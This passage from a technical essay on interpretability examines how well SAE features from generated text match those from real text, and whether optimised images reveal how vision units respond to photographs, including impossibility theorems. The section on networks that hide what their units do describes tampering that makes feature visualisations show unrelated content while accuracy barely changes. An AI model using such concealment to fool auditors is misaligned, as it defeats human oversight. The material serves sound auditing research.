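The threshold matters more, because the algorithm pairs latents even when they have little in common. Ghosh and colleagues matched SAEs trained on 5 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. One pair with medium similarity consisted of a latent for medical terms and one for mathematical expressions and code.

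Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they rarely reach a similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries in a 512-dimensional space, and no pair reached 0.7. On held-out text, the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent's second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. An analyst with some real text can compare the activations of matched latents on it in the same way.

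Matching shows that two SAEs found the same feature, but it doesn't show that the model uses that feature. Both SAEs could pick up a pattern that is common in the text but doesn't affect the model's output, so matched features still need causal tests.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, after discarding latents that never fire, an analyst has 1,000 features from generated text and 900 from real text, and that 700 pairs match. These numbers are invented. Then

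precision = 700 / 1,000 = 0.70

recall = 700 / 900 ≈ 0.78.

Precision is the share of features from generated text that also turn up on real text, here 700 of 1,000. The other 300 may be spurious. Recall is the share of features from real text that also turn up on generated text, here 700 of 900, and the remaining 200 may be missed mechanisms. With one-to-one matching, precision could not have exceeded 0.90, because real text yielded only 900 features to match. If the SAE trained on generated text had split one real feature into two narrower ones, at most one of them would count as a match.

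These figures give every feature equal weight, although some fire far more often than others. Suppose each matched feature fires on 0.4% of tokens in both kinds of text, and each of the 200 missed features on 0.1% of real tokens. Suppose also that the 300 unmatched features from generated text each fire on 1% of generated tokens, perhaps because they respond to repetitive loops. Weighting each feature by its firing frequency gives

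weighted precision = (700 × 0.4) / (700 × 0.4 + 300 × 1) ≈ 0.48

weighted recall = (700 × 0.4) / (700 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93.

The generated text now seems to miss very little of what happens on real text, but more than half of the feature activity that the analyst sees on it comes from features with no match. (Precision has to use frequencies on generated text. Weighting by frequency on real text would give no weight to spurious features that never fire there, so the error would disappear from the score.)

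Weighted recall is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to explain most of what a model does on ordinary text, but it is less useful for an auditor looking for a backdoor. A backdoor feature that fires on one token in a million would barely affect weighted recall, so the auditor could get a score of 0.93 and still miss it.

### Disagreement between runs on real data

Precision and recall are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same real data also disagree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its closest match in the other SAE was the same whether they compared decoder weights or encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires, and if both similarities were at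 least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of the 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

In the invented example, the analyst could train a second SAE on real text with a new seed. If it matched 720 of the first SAE's 900 features, its recall would be 0.80, and the 0.78 from generated text would be almost as good as retraining on real text. If it matched 880, using generated text would have lowered recall by about 20 percentage points.

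The baseline varies so much that the analyst has to measure it for each SAE. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter model with three seeds and counted the latents that reappeared in both other runs. The share was 64% when the SAE could use 64 latents per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256, an analyst could learn almost nothing about the generated text from poor agreement between generated and real text. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic and report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. That score is not directly comparable with the 42% and 30% because it is the average similarity between matched features rather than the share above a threshold.

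A baseline can also be too high. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, and suspect that this helped another team match features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent stability of one SAE design to shared starting weights. Data order may matter too. Paulo and Belrose, like Lim and colleagues, trained every seed on the same text in the same order, which is impossible when comparing real with generated text. The fairest baseline would probably use two SAEs with different seeds, trained on separate samples of real text, each the same size as the generated sample. Cho and colleagues report a Shared Feature Ratio for generated text, but it compares two seeds trained on the same text, so it measures stability between seeds rather than transfer to real data.

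This disagreement also makes it harder to call an unmatched feature spurious. Even with nine SAEs trained on the same data, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one, and some of these had clear and accurate descriptions. A feature from generated text that has no match in one SAE trained on real text might have a match in another.

One solution is to train several SAEs on real text and see which features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing even four times as many unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. Recall on the stable features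 is therefore a fairer test of generated text than recall on all the features from a single run.

The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Some unmatched features from generated text may likewise be different ways of dividing up a region that the model also uses on real text. An analyst can check this by measuring how much of each unmatched direction lies within the space spanned by the unstable features from real text, and doing the same for random directions as a baseline.

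## Whether optimised images show what real images activate

Researchers have tested some of these claims directly in image classifiers. They have asked people to study a unit's optimised images and predict how it responds to photographs. They have also compared the activations that optimised images and photographs cause in each layer.

### The case for optimised images

The photographs that activate a unit most can mislead, because objects that often occur together also appear together in photographs. InceptionV1 unit 3b:379 responds to curves, but many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so an analyst who saw only those might conclude that it detects clocks. Optimisation that starts from noise should add hands or numerals only if they raise the activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued on these grounds that optimisation separates the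 features that make a unit respond from those that only tend to appear with them.

They also wrote that feature visualisation would never be enough by itself and recommended combining it with other tools. Strong regularisers make the optimised images more realistic but can let misleading correlations back in. The researchers checked their own interpretations against photographs, which an analyst without real data cannot do.

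Rewarding differences between several optimised images can reveal some of the other patterns a unit responds to. For one unit deep in InceptionV1, the resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the same technique to units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. Every image contained such a boundary, and the researchers were fairly confident that any other pattern the units detected would also have appeared. That inference is reasonable for patterns that activate the unit about as strongly as the boundary does. But the search still favours high activations, so it could easily miss a pattern that activates the unit half as strongly.

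### The curve detectors

Curve detectors are a well-documented case in which optimised images and photographs lead to the same conclusion. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one layer of InceptionV1. They wanted to show that the units respond to curves rather than to something correlated with curves, respond to many kinds of curve, and have no important second function. Optimising images to activate these units produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded differences between images. But they recognised that a unit could behave quite differently at lower activations, and saw "no substitute" for looking at its responses to real images.

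The researchers did much of this work on unit 3b:379. One of them sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing the activations. The labels matched the activations well. The researchers also traced which units in the previous layer had made 3b:379 respond to each image, and found that the curves in the images were responsible. Some images that the labeller had marked as having no curve contained faint curves.

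Photographs rarely contain clean curves, so the researchers drew their own. The best drawings activated 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Its response barely depended on colour or brightness. Drawings of angles activated it less, but the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used InceptionV1's weights to work out how it detects curves, then built a small network by hand to detect them the same way. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did.

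An analyst with only the weights could have optimised the images, drawn the curves and built the artificial units. For this family of units, all three methods would have led to the right description, but they would not have shown how the unit usually responds. It fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the weak responses are to images that the labeller did not count as curves. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each case by the size of the activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. The unit might also have another use at low activations, which an optimised image would be unlikely to show.

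The optimised images also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, and the researchers have no firm explanation for them. One of their hypotheses is that real curves often come with such lines, such as wheel spokes or the marks around a clock face. If so, the network has learned to respond to something that accompanies curves, and optimisation has correctly reproduced it. Optimisation can separate what raises the activation from what merely occurs alongside it, but it can't remove a correlation that the network itself relies on.

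In tests with drawn curves, another unit, 4a:406, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other orientations. Photographs showed that it instead detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

The curve study also missed some features. The ten units left gaps in the orientations they covered, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that SAEs found additional curve detectors in those gaps. These detectors were not apparent from individual neurons, so optimising an image for each neuron would probably not have revealed them.

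Curve detectors are a favourable case because they lie only a few layers from the input and people can easily recognise and draw curves. Even so, the researchers expected to spend a week on them and took months. Few units in a large network will be studied this closely, so it matters how well people can interpret an ordinary unit from its optimised images alone.

### Predicting responses to photographs

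Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on units from across InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) for images. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The references were either optimised images or photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. One came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the test as easy as possible.

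The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. With no reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and on average 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline, and were surprised that participants did better with them.

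The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were correct 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than people who were new to neural networks. Since publications often show only one image per unit, some trials in this experiment used a single strongly activating reference. Accuracy then fell to about 64% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. The first experiment had also compared randomly chosen units with units picked because their optimised images were easy to interpret. The difference was small and not statistically significant, so the 82% does not seem to depend on choosing easily interpreted units.

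For an analyst who has no photographs, the most relevant comparison is between optimised images and no images at all. By that standard, the optimised images were very useful, because people without special training could learn something from them about what the units respond to in photographs.

The optimised images' disadvantage relative to photographs is harder to interpret. They may show features that matter little in photographs, or they may show the right features in a form people find hard to recognise. The test could also have favoured photographs. If a unit detects fur, its top nine photographs might all show dogs on lawns, and a participant could pick another dog on a lawn without realising the fur mattered. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is fair if the analyst only wants to predict activations, but a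 person can predict them well and still be wrong about what causes them.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that depends more on knowing what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a plain square, trying every position. They kept two copies, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with it where it did so least. Participants studied nine reference images and chose the copy that activated the unit more. For a fur detector and a photograph of a dog on a lawn, participants would have to judge whether covering the dog's back matters more than covering its face, which takes more than recognising the scene.

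Optimised images helped people about as much as photographs did, although they should have helped more if they isolate causes. People chose correctly 67% of the time with optimised images and 60% of the time with no reference images. Scores were also between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Always choosing the copy with the main object least covered, without using the references, scored 63%. Each condition had 50 online participants. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better.

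These results count against the view that optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do. But photographs also no longer outperformed optimised images. Part of their earlier advantage may have come from participants matching whole scenes, which helps less when both choices are copies of one photograph. The task may also have been too hard to reveal a real difference. A square of fixed size cannot neatly cover the part of the image that matters, and participants tended to do better when the activations of the two copies differed more.

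Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the earlier task of choosing between two different photographs. They tested 767 units from nine networks on more than 1,900 people. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for every network on which they compared the two. They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the strongly activating choice from about the 99th percentile of a unit's range instead of the extreme, and making a similar change at the other end. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance.

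ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so roughly 12,800 of them activate a unit more strongly than the photograph at the 99th percentile. Optimised images helped people recognise the most extreme of these but helped little with the rest. People were more accurate with reference photographs on the most extreme images, but their accuracy also dropped sharply on less extreme ones. Much of the problem may therefore come from describing a unit by its most extreme examples, whether real or generated.

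### Whether optimised images activate the same units

People can recognise a cat in a photograph or a line drawing, but the drawing has no fur texture. A network could similarly give an optimised image and a photograph the same label while using different units to get there. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer because each corresponds to one known class, and followed these steps:

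1. Optimise images for a class, such as cats.
2. Run these images through the network, along with photographs of that class and of other classes, and record the activations in every layer.
3. For each layer, calculate the Spearman correlation between the activations from pairs of images. This replaces the activations with their ranks, so it is high when the same units are among the most active for both images, whatever the exact values.
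4. Average the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (r_same), two photographs of different classes (r_diff), and a photograph and an optimised image of the same class (r_opt).
5. Rescale the result so that 0 means no more alike than photographs of different classes, and 1 means as alike as photographs of the same class:

s = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

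As an invented example, suppose the average correlation in some layer is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.21 between a cat photograph and an optimised cat. The score is then (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues compared only some of the possible pairs, using ten randomly chosen classes with ten optimised images each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. In the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that the activations for an optimised image of a cat were no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

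The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. They accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in its fine details, and so activate the earliest layers differently. But the scores were also low in layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should activate units for paws and ears.

Optimised images might fail this test only because they are unusual. To check, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the rescaling with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only classes absent from ImageNet. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They conclude that differing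 from ImageNet by this much can't explain the result, though a larger difference might.

This control is limited because it compares unusual photographs only with each other. Two photographs from an unfamiliar collection could activate similar units while both differed from typical ImageNet photographs. A closer control would compare cat photographs with cat drawings. If drawings also scored near 0, a low score would be compatible with the network recognising the right object.

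### What a different path implies

The original test covers last-layer units in one network, with one optimisation method. An image optimised for a class depends on the whole network, whereas an image optimised for a curve detector depends only on the first few layers. The result therefore doesn't show that optimised images of curves are misleading, and the evidence from photographs suggests they aren't. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

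Some of the dissimilarity may come from image layout, because the correlation treats each position in a layer separately. If a photograph has one cat's face in the centre and an optimised image has several scattered around the edges, the same features will appear in different places and lower the correlation. Photographs of the same class probably share more of their layout, since the main object is often near the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

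The score also gives equal weight to units that affect the class and units that don't. A cat photograph and an optimised cat could share the small set of units that drive the cat score but differ in thousands of others that respond to the background. A high score would also be ambiguous because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, similar activations in the last third of the network do not prove that they arose in the same way. To find out whether the two images activate the same mechanism, an analyst needs to ablate candidate units and compare the effects on both.

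Even if the paths differ, an analyst can still describe the unit correctly. The last-layer units in this test have known labels, and an optimised image that an analyst recognises as a cat gives the correct label for the cat unit. The human experiments support this more generally, since people could not have reached 82% if the optimised images were unrelated to how the units respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different paths may explain why photographs were even more helpful.

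Claims about circuits are at greater risk. Suppose an analyst optimises an image for the cat unit, finds which earlier units it activates, and reports them as the circuit that recognises cats. If the test result is correct for the first two thirds of the network, many of those units may contribute little when the network processes a photograph of a cat. The analyst would also miss units that photographs activate but the optimised image does not. Both errors can occur even when the optimised image gives the correct label for the cat unit.

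Passing the test would not prove that an image is reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, but an optimised image of realistic cows on grass would activate the network much as the photographs do. The image would pass the test, but an analyst could mistake the grass detector for a cow detector.

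Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and running the path test on any new method. Someone without real data would therefore use an optimised image only as a source of candidate descriptions of what a unit responds to. The curve study suggests a way to test these descriptions by drawing new images that vary the supposed feature and checking whether the unit's response changes as predicted.

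### Newer methods and networks

The path test used the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, so an analyst can't predict MACO's score from its result. MACO gives every image the average Fourier magnitudes of photographs, so it might do better in early layers. But an image with natural magnitudes can still have an unnatural arrangement of objects, and activations in the middle layers may depend more on that arrangement.

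Adversarially robust networks offer another possible improvement. Developers train them on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. This makes the networks less sensitive to patterns that people barely notice, so a search has fewer such patterns to exploit. In the experiments by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, optimised images from a robust ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from a standard ResNet-50, and more helpful than those from every other network in the study except InceptionV1. Photographs from ImageNet were still far more helpful.

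Geirhos and colleagues also examined a robust ResNet-50 to see whether they could manipulate its optimised images, but they did not run the path test on it. Activations from optimised images and photographs were closer in size than in a standard network, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimised image. This removes one sign that the search has left the network's normal range. Even so, a small classifier trained on InceptionV1's optimised images could tell the robust network's optimised images from photographs with 99% accuracy. The images therefore still differ consistently from photographs, though the difference may not affect the features the network uses.

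Across the networks that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel studied, optimised images tended to be less helpful for networks that classified photographs more accurately. This may be partly because the standard search was originally tuned for InceptionV1. The researchers adjusted the most important settings for each network but could not revisit every choice. They made no optimised images for the vision transformers in the study because there was no generally accepted method.

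Activation maximisation can target directions in a layer's activations as well as single units. *SALVE* (2025) describes how to optimise images for SAE latents that are important for a particular class. Such an image can suggest what a latent represents, but, as with single units, it is uncertain whether photographs activate the latent for the same reason.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares optimised images with real ones more directly. It takes concepts that a method called CRAFT found in an image classifier, such as those behind the classes "chain saw" and "golf ball", and optimises an image for each. It shows each optimised image next to the pieces of photographs that most activate the same concept, and concludes that the two match. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimises images for concept activation vectors, which are directions found by training a simple classifier on activations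 from images with and without a concept. The images for six concepts, including "boat" and "horse", were sometimes hard to interpret but contained exaggerated features related to the intended concept.

These comparisons make it less likely that the optimised images are meaningless, but they are weaker evidence than the human experiments. Someone who already knows that a picture should show a golf ball may find dimples in an ambiguous texture. A viewer also cannot tell from the picture which units the network used to process it. A stricter test would hide the concept's name and have people use the optimised images to predict which photographs activate the direction, including ones that activate it only moderately.

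## What a maximising input can and cannot prove about a unit

Experiments with photographs show how much optimised images helped people understand particular units in the networks tested. An analyst without photographs cannot repeat those experiments on a new network, so they have to ask what an optimised image guarantees about the unit's response to other inputs.

If a unit's activation reaches 10 on some image, the weights allow an activation of 10. A single input can therefore prove that a behaviour exists, which is useful to someone looking for a backdoor. The image doesn't prove that 10 is the maximum, because a step-by-step search can stop at an image that only activates the unit more than similar images do. It also doesn't show how the unit responds to other inputs.

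### Two units with the same maximum

Suppose that images differ only in the contrast x of a striped pattern, from 0 (no stripes) to 1 (black and white stripes), and that every photograph has a contrast between 0.2 and 0.8. Two units compute

A(x) = 5x + 25·ReLU(x − 0.8)

B(x) = 45x − 50·ReLU(x − 0.2) + 25·ReLU(x − 0.8).

| Contrast | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
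| Unit B | 0 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 10 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at contrast 0 and their maximum of 10 at contrast 1, so a perfect search returns the same two images for each. A's activation rises with contrast, and on photographs it stays below 5, the midpoint of the range. B's activation on photographs falls from 9 to 6 as contrast rises, so it is always higher than A's. An analyst who saw only the two images from the search might wrongly conclude that B's activation also rises with contrast on photographs.

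Since the analyst has the same information about both units, any rule for predicting activations gives the same answer for both. At contrast 0.2 the true values are 1 and 9, so the prediction is wrong by at least 4 for one of them.

### No rule for reading the images is always right

Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They treat a unit as a function f whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, and assume a perfect search that returns

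Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

For a unit with activation function f, Φ(f) consists of the inputs that give the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations. A decoder D is any rule that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation on every input. It could be a formula or a person looking at the pictures. Its score is its largest error over all inputs, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞.

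One decoder ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint of the range. Proposition 1 states that its error is never more than half the range:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every unit f, there is a unit f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2.

The proof uses two functions that resemble A and B. One stays at its minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max, then rises. The other rises from x_min and reaches its maximum by the halfway point. At that point the two functions differ by the full range, so any single prediction must be off by at least half the range for at least one of them.

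Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of deciding whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Unless f is constant, there is again a unit f′ with the same Φ, and some input for which the decoder picks the wrong end. People did better than chance at a similar task with photographs, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a decoder can be right about the units in one network and wrong about other possible units. The optimised images don't show which kind of unit the analyst has.

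The theorems concern the largest error over all images, including ones no camera would produce, so they don't show that predictions fail on most photographs. But the average error can also be large. If inputs are spread evenly between x_min and x_max, the two functions in the proof differ by half the range on average, so any decoder's average error is at least a quarter of the range for one of them.

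### What the analyst would need to know

Knowing more about the unit rules out some of the alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues worked through ten kinds of function, starting with a "black box" about which the analyst knows nothing:

| What the analyst knows about the unit | Can they predict activations to any chosen accuracy? | Can they tell which end of the range is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | No | No |
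| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises average loss on some data distribution | No | No |
| Its activation changes at a rate of at most L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or evenly sloping pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (never falls as inputs rise, or never rises) | No | No |
| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
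| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The third row is weaker than it looks, because the theorem allows f and f′ to have different training distributions. An analyst who knows that a network was trained on photographs of everyday objects has more information than this row assumes. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether that information would make predictions reliable.

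A limit L on a unit's rate of change helps only if it is tight. In the stripes example, the activation must rise from 0 to 10 as the contrast goes from 0 to 1, so L is at least 10. If L is exactly 10, the activation must rise in a straight line, and the analyst can predict it perfectly. If L is 15, the activation at contrast 0.5 must be between 2.5 and 7.5. Once L reaches 20, guessing the midpoint again gives the best guarantee. For convex units, the error that no decoder can rule out falls from half the range to a quarter.

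Even for an affine unit, the maximising and minimising images don't determine how the unit responds to other images. Take an image with two pixels, p and q, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes 0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1 and another computes 0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9. Both reach their maximum of 1 when p = 1 and q = 0, and their minimum of 0 when p = 0 and q = 1. But when both pixels are 1, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The search pushes each pixel to its limit, so the resulting image shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

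A regulariser can solve this. If the pixels have no limits and the analyst maximises w·x + b − λ‖x‖², the best image is x = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. The analyst can then work out w and b, and so predict every activation. Real units are not affine over all images, but a ReLU network is affine within any region where the same units stay on. The analyst could therefore learn from the image how the unit behaves in that image's region, but a photograph may well fall in a different one.

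Geirhos and colleagues tested whether units that are closer to affine are easier to interpret. They optimised images for 84 InceptionV1 units, starting from photographs that already activated them strongly, and measured how much the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and the interpretability score). However, interpretability had no clear relation to how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, so the evidence is weak.

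*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for another kind of explanation, a minimal set of concepts that guarantees a classifier's decision. The guarantee is exact if the next layer is linear and the activations have known limits. Ordinary ReLU activations have no upper limit, and estimating one from samples gives only a statistical guarantee.

### Networks that hide what their units do

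The misleading unit f′ can exist in a network that works well. Geirhos and colleagues built one by altering InceptionV1. They trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the images that a search produces, and used its output E as a switch, with E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for optimised images. If u is the activation of the unit for feathers and v is the activation of the unit for doughnuts, the new unit computes

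ReLU(v − kE) + ReLU(u − k(1 − E)),

where k is at least as large as u and v. On a photograph the first term is zero, so the unit responds to feathers. During a search the second term is zero, so the optimised image shows a doughnut.

The researchers did this for the whole last layer, so that each unit's image showed an unrelated class. They could also make an image show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%, and it fell because the switch occasionally misclassified a photograph as an optimised image. The trick works because searches that start from noise produce images quite unlike photographs at every step.

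Silent units achieve a similar effect without a classifier, because they respond only to activations higher than any that natural images cause. Adversarially robust networks should have a lower rate of change L, but Geirhos and colleagues added nearly silent units to a robust ResNet-50 and again made a layer's optimised images almost identical, while accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%. Photographs are not a complete defence, since Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues changed which photographs activated a network's units most, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point (*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, 2023).

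Some units are silent even in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) found 13 channels near the start of a ResNet34 that output zero on every photograph in ImageNet's validation set. Replacing these zeros with random positive values raised the network's loss by 1.27, so later layers do respond to these channels. But because the values were set directly, the experiment doesn't show that any image could activate the channels.

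Silent units are also common in language models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) ran more than 20 million tokens through Meta's OPT-66b and found layers in which over 70% of neurons never fired. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalised activity during training and found that more than 30% of neurons were silent over about a million tokens. Voita and colleagues point out that such neurons may be unable to fire at all, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. If an optimised input activates one, the analyst could have found a spurious mechanism or a real response to something rare, such as a backdoor trigger.

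### What ordinary training makes likely

The theorems prove that a misleading unit exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often this happens.

Networks that agree on all real data can differ on other inputs, and *Position* (2026) proves this for many flexible kinds of function when the data lie on a thin surface within the space of inputs. Ordinary training can also produce such differences. In *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), ten networks with different random starting weights fitted the same training region equally well but made different predictions outside it.

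Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain why for a simple case. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the data never vary from zero in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. Suppose that the data leave ℓ of the d input directions unused, and that k of the m hidden units are active on some input. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

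√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adds that, in the same kind of network, two sets of random starting weights give almost unrelated gradients in these directions.

Activation maximisation follows the gradient, so part of the resulting image may reflect the random starting weights rather than anything the network learned. Smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights during training both reduce the problem. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the unused weights by 1 − ηλ. If η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, they shrink by about 10% after 100,000 steps and 63% after a million. The proofs by Melamed and colleagues cover two-layer networks with data on a flat subspace. Photographs do not lie on a flat subspace, but the team saw similar effects in experiments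 with deeper networks.

A unit's highest activations may reveal little about its usual role. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated each channel of a ResNet-50 and measured the effect on every validation photograph. On average, the 15 photographs that most strongly activated a channel accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. Those 15 had, on average, more than eight times the effect of an average photograph, but they were too few to account for much of the total. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so an image optimised to activate it would probably not show the animals.

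*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. One neuron in a Llama model activated in the middle of its range on technology news and near the top on stories that mixed technology with business.

### Several inputs instead of one

The analyst can search for more than one maximum. In the stripes example, one extra search, starting at contrast 0.1, is enough to tell the two units apart. The search climbs to contrast 1 for unit A but stops at 0.2 for unit B, where the activation is 9.

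Repeated searches can also show which parts of an image are accidental. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised inputs for a model that predicts brain activity, targeting a region known to respond to faces. The results were consistently face-like, but the one with the highest activation was not the clearest face. Keeping only that image would have given weaker evidence than looking at them all.

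Finding more maxima still doesn't prove how a unit responds to other inputs, because two functions can share five or ten peaks and differ everywhere between them. The analyst can't test every combination of pixel values either, since ten brightness levels for each of just 100 pixels would require 10^100 images. The analyst can vary a few chosen properties, as the curve study did with orientation and curvature. That gives good evidence about how the unit responds to those properties, but not about properties the analyst didn't think to vary.

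### The corresponding limit for sampled text

Text sampled from a model does not maximise anything, so the theorems don't apply to it. The analyst sees a unit's whole range of activations, with each level appearing roughly as often as it does when the model writes. If the model's text had the same distribution as real text, averages over the samples would approach those on real text as the number of samples grew.

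Theorem 1 has a counterpart for limited samples. Suppose two units respond identically to all text except one kind of document, which the model generates with probability p. The chance that n samples include no document of this kind is (1 − p)^n, and if they include none, no method can use those samples to distinguish the units. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about outputs. Unless a sample is enormous, it will look the same whether an output has a probability of 10^−10 or 10^−20. Collecting more samples makes this limit less severe, which is not true of the limit for optimised images.

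A second limit is that the model's text differs from real text. If a behaviour is absent from 195,000 samples, the analyst can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.0015% of the model's texts would show it. If no kind of document is more than 10 times as common in real text as in the model's text, the upper bound for real text is 10 times higher, or 0.015%. But the analyst needs real text to estimate that ratio, and no finite ratio is large enough if truncation rules out some kind of real document.

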